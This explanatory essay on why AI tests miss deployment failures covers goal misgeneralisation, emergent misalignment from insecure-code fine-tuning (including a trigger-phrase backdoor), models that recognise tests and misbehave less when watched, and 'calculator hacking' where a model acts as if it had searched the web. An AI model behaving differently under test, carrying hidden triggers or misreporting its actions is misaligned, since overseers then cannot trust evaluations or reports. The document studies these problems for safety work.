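Some failures are common in deployment but don't show up in an in-distribution test. In a well-known example from 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

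This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward on every training level, so testing on similar held-out levels could not show which goal the agent had learned. Random checks in deployment would have revealed the problem within a few games. Putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of the training levels removed much of the problem.

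Language models can change in less predictable ways. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of held-out coding requests, so by an ordinary ID test it had learned its task. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

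They called this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. A coding test would therefore be little help in identifying which of the two models gave hostile answers elsewhere. Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced it, and found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

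These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they do not show how often ordinary training has such effects. Failures that occur 6% or 20% of the time are also easy to find by checking real conversations. But in one variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Checking conversations without the phrase would therefore give almost no information about how the model behaves when someone uses it.

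### When a model can tell a test from real use

Checks on a separate test set support a claim about deployment only if the test inputs and deployment inputs are alike in every respect that affects the model's behaviour. Whether an input looks like a test may be one such respect. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, though some researchers also use the term for a tendency to act on the difference.

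Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave separate copies of the model complete conversations and asked whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an *alignment test* (one that checks for misbehaviour such as deception), and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing it.

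| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The first column shows what the model can detect when asked, and overstates how often it considers the matter unprompted. The model's judgements seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

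Other measurements suggest that models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged conversations from 13 benchmarks and from real use. They gave a random test conversation a higher "test" score than a random real one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper cites an earlier benchmark that reported up to 83% overall and 95% for agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, and the corresponding figure was above 70% at every model's best layer. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it could be a difference in topic or style.

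The ability seems to grow without anyone training for it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a part of o3's training that came before any safety training. Over this period, the model's reasoning mentioned alignment tests in a growing share of its responses to such tests, from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included none.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when a conversation looks like a test and misbehaves in 1% of other conversations. If 99% of test conversations look like tests, the measured failure rate is 0.01%. If 5.4% of real conversations look like tests, the failure rate in deployment is 0.95%, about 95 times as high. Adding more test conversations would make the 0.01% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

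There is evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. Altering a network's activity can have side effects, so the model's rate in real use could be lower than 8%, but the result makes the 0% hard to trust.

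Checking real conversations avoids this problem if someone selects the conversations at random after the model has answered, because the input then can't indicate which ones will be checked. The sample must also cover every kind of use that the developer wants to make claims about. However, these checks come too late to inform a decision about release or to prevent an irreversible failure.

### Replaying real conversations before release

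Williams and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit before release. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They graded these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of its own simulated conversations as tests, and 5.38% of real ones.

They compared forecasts for several GPT-5-series models with what happened after release, working retrospectively for all but GPT-5.4. Across the models, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and they had a set of difficult prompts from earlier use. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a forecast of no change on the score they had chosen in advance,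 largely because many rates barely changed.

The simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a behaviour called *calculator hacking*. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked, so better engineering might reduce them.

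Like any random sample, the method can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. Their main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Long tasks are also harder to test because the simulation replaces only one response. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI writes that a test should reflect both the distribution and the length of real runs.

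### Broadening the training set

Developers can also try to make rare failures less likely. The researcher who gave the forks example suggests training language models on a wider range of important decisions, such as whether to resist human control, in many different contexts, in the hope that fewer situations in deployment will be far from anything in training. In CoinRun, the agent learned to look for the coin from a small number of varied levels, which gives this idea some support.

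A commenter objected that Anthropic seemed to have done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising tests. The researcher accepted that this was bad news. Perhaps the added scenarios were too few and too similar, so the model learned to recognise the type of scenario instead of the intended principle. If so, more varied contexts might help, though the researcher was unsure how much. Training on such scenarios cannot be the only cause of evaluation awareness, because OpenAI saw it increase in o3 without such training.

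A fair test would train two copies of a model, one with the added scenarios and one without, and exclude several whole families of scenarios from the training of both. Broader training would succeed if it reduced misbehaviour on those families and in random samples of real conversations. The objection would be right if it reduced misbehaviour only on scenarios that the model can recognise as tests.

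Such a test requires many conversations when failures are rare. If the added scenarios halved the failure rate in real use from 0.1% to 0.05%, investigators would need to grade about 47,000 conversations from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a high-stakes setting, users would also need protection from the failures being counted, such as having a person approve every action.

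### Caution on unfamiliar inputs

Another response is to train the model to ask for help or do nothing when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Asking can resolve ambiguities that the model could not resolve by thinking longer. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop, its training data does not show whether it is allowed to knock over a vase, but its owner can tell it.

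The main difficulty is knowing when the agent should ask for help. When Tu Trinh and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in 2024, sophisticated methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did poorly. A simple rule that the agent asks for help if the level is still unfinished after a while did better. This fits the earlier finding that detectors often measure something other than what the developer needs to know. A level with the coin in a new place looks almost the same as a training level, so nothing in it would make an agent that has learned to run right uncertain.

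Results are more encouraging when a system can ask for help. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2025) designed an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophic errors. They proved that its performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof applies to a mathematical model of learning, not a large language model, and assumes the mentor can answer in time.

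Vamshi Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler measure for language models. They added to an agent's instructions that it could quit, and should if it could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. That is a large gain for one paragraph of text, but an average is weak evidence about the rare failures that matter most in a high-stakes setting. A model that misbehaves deliberately would also have no reason to ask or quit, so this approach mainly guards against honest mistakes.

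To test whether a cautious system asks for help when it needs to, investigators should choose unfamiliar situations without consulting its developers, then count the harmful errors it makes without first asking a person. They should compare it with a system that asks equally often but at random. If both ask on 1% of decisions, the random one will prevent about 1% of the harmful errors. If the cautious system prevents half of them, that is far more than chance would explain. At a million decisions a day, though, its developer would still need people to answer 10,000 questions daily.
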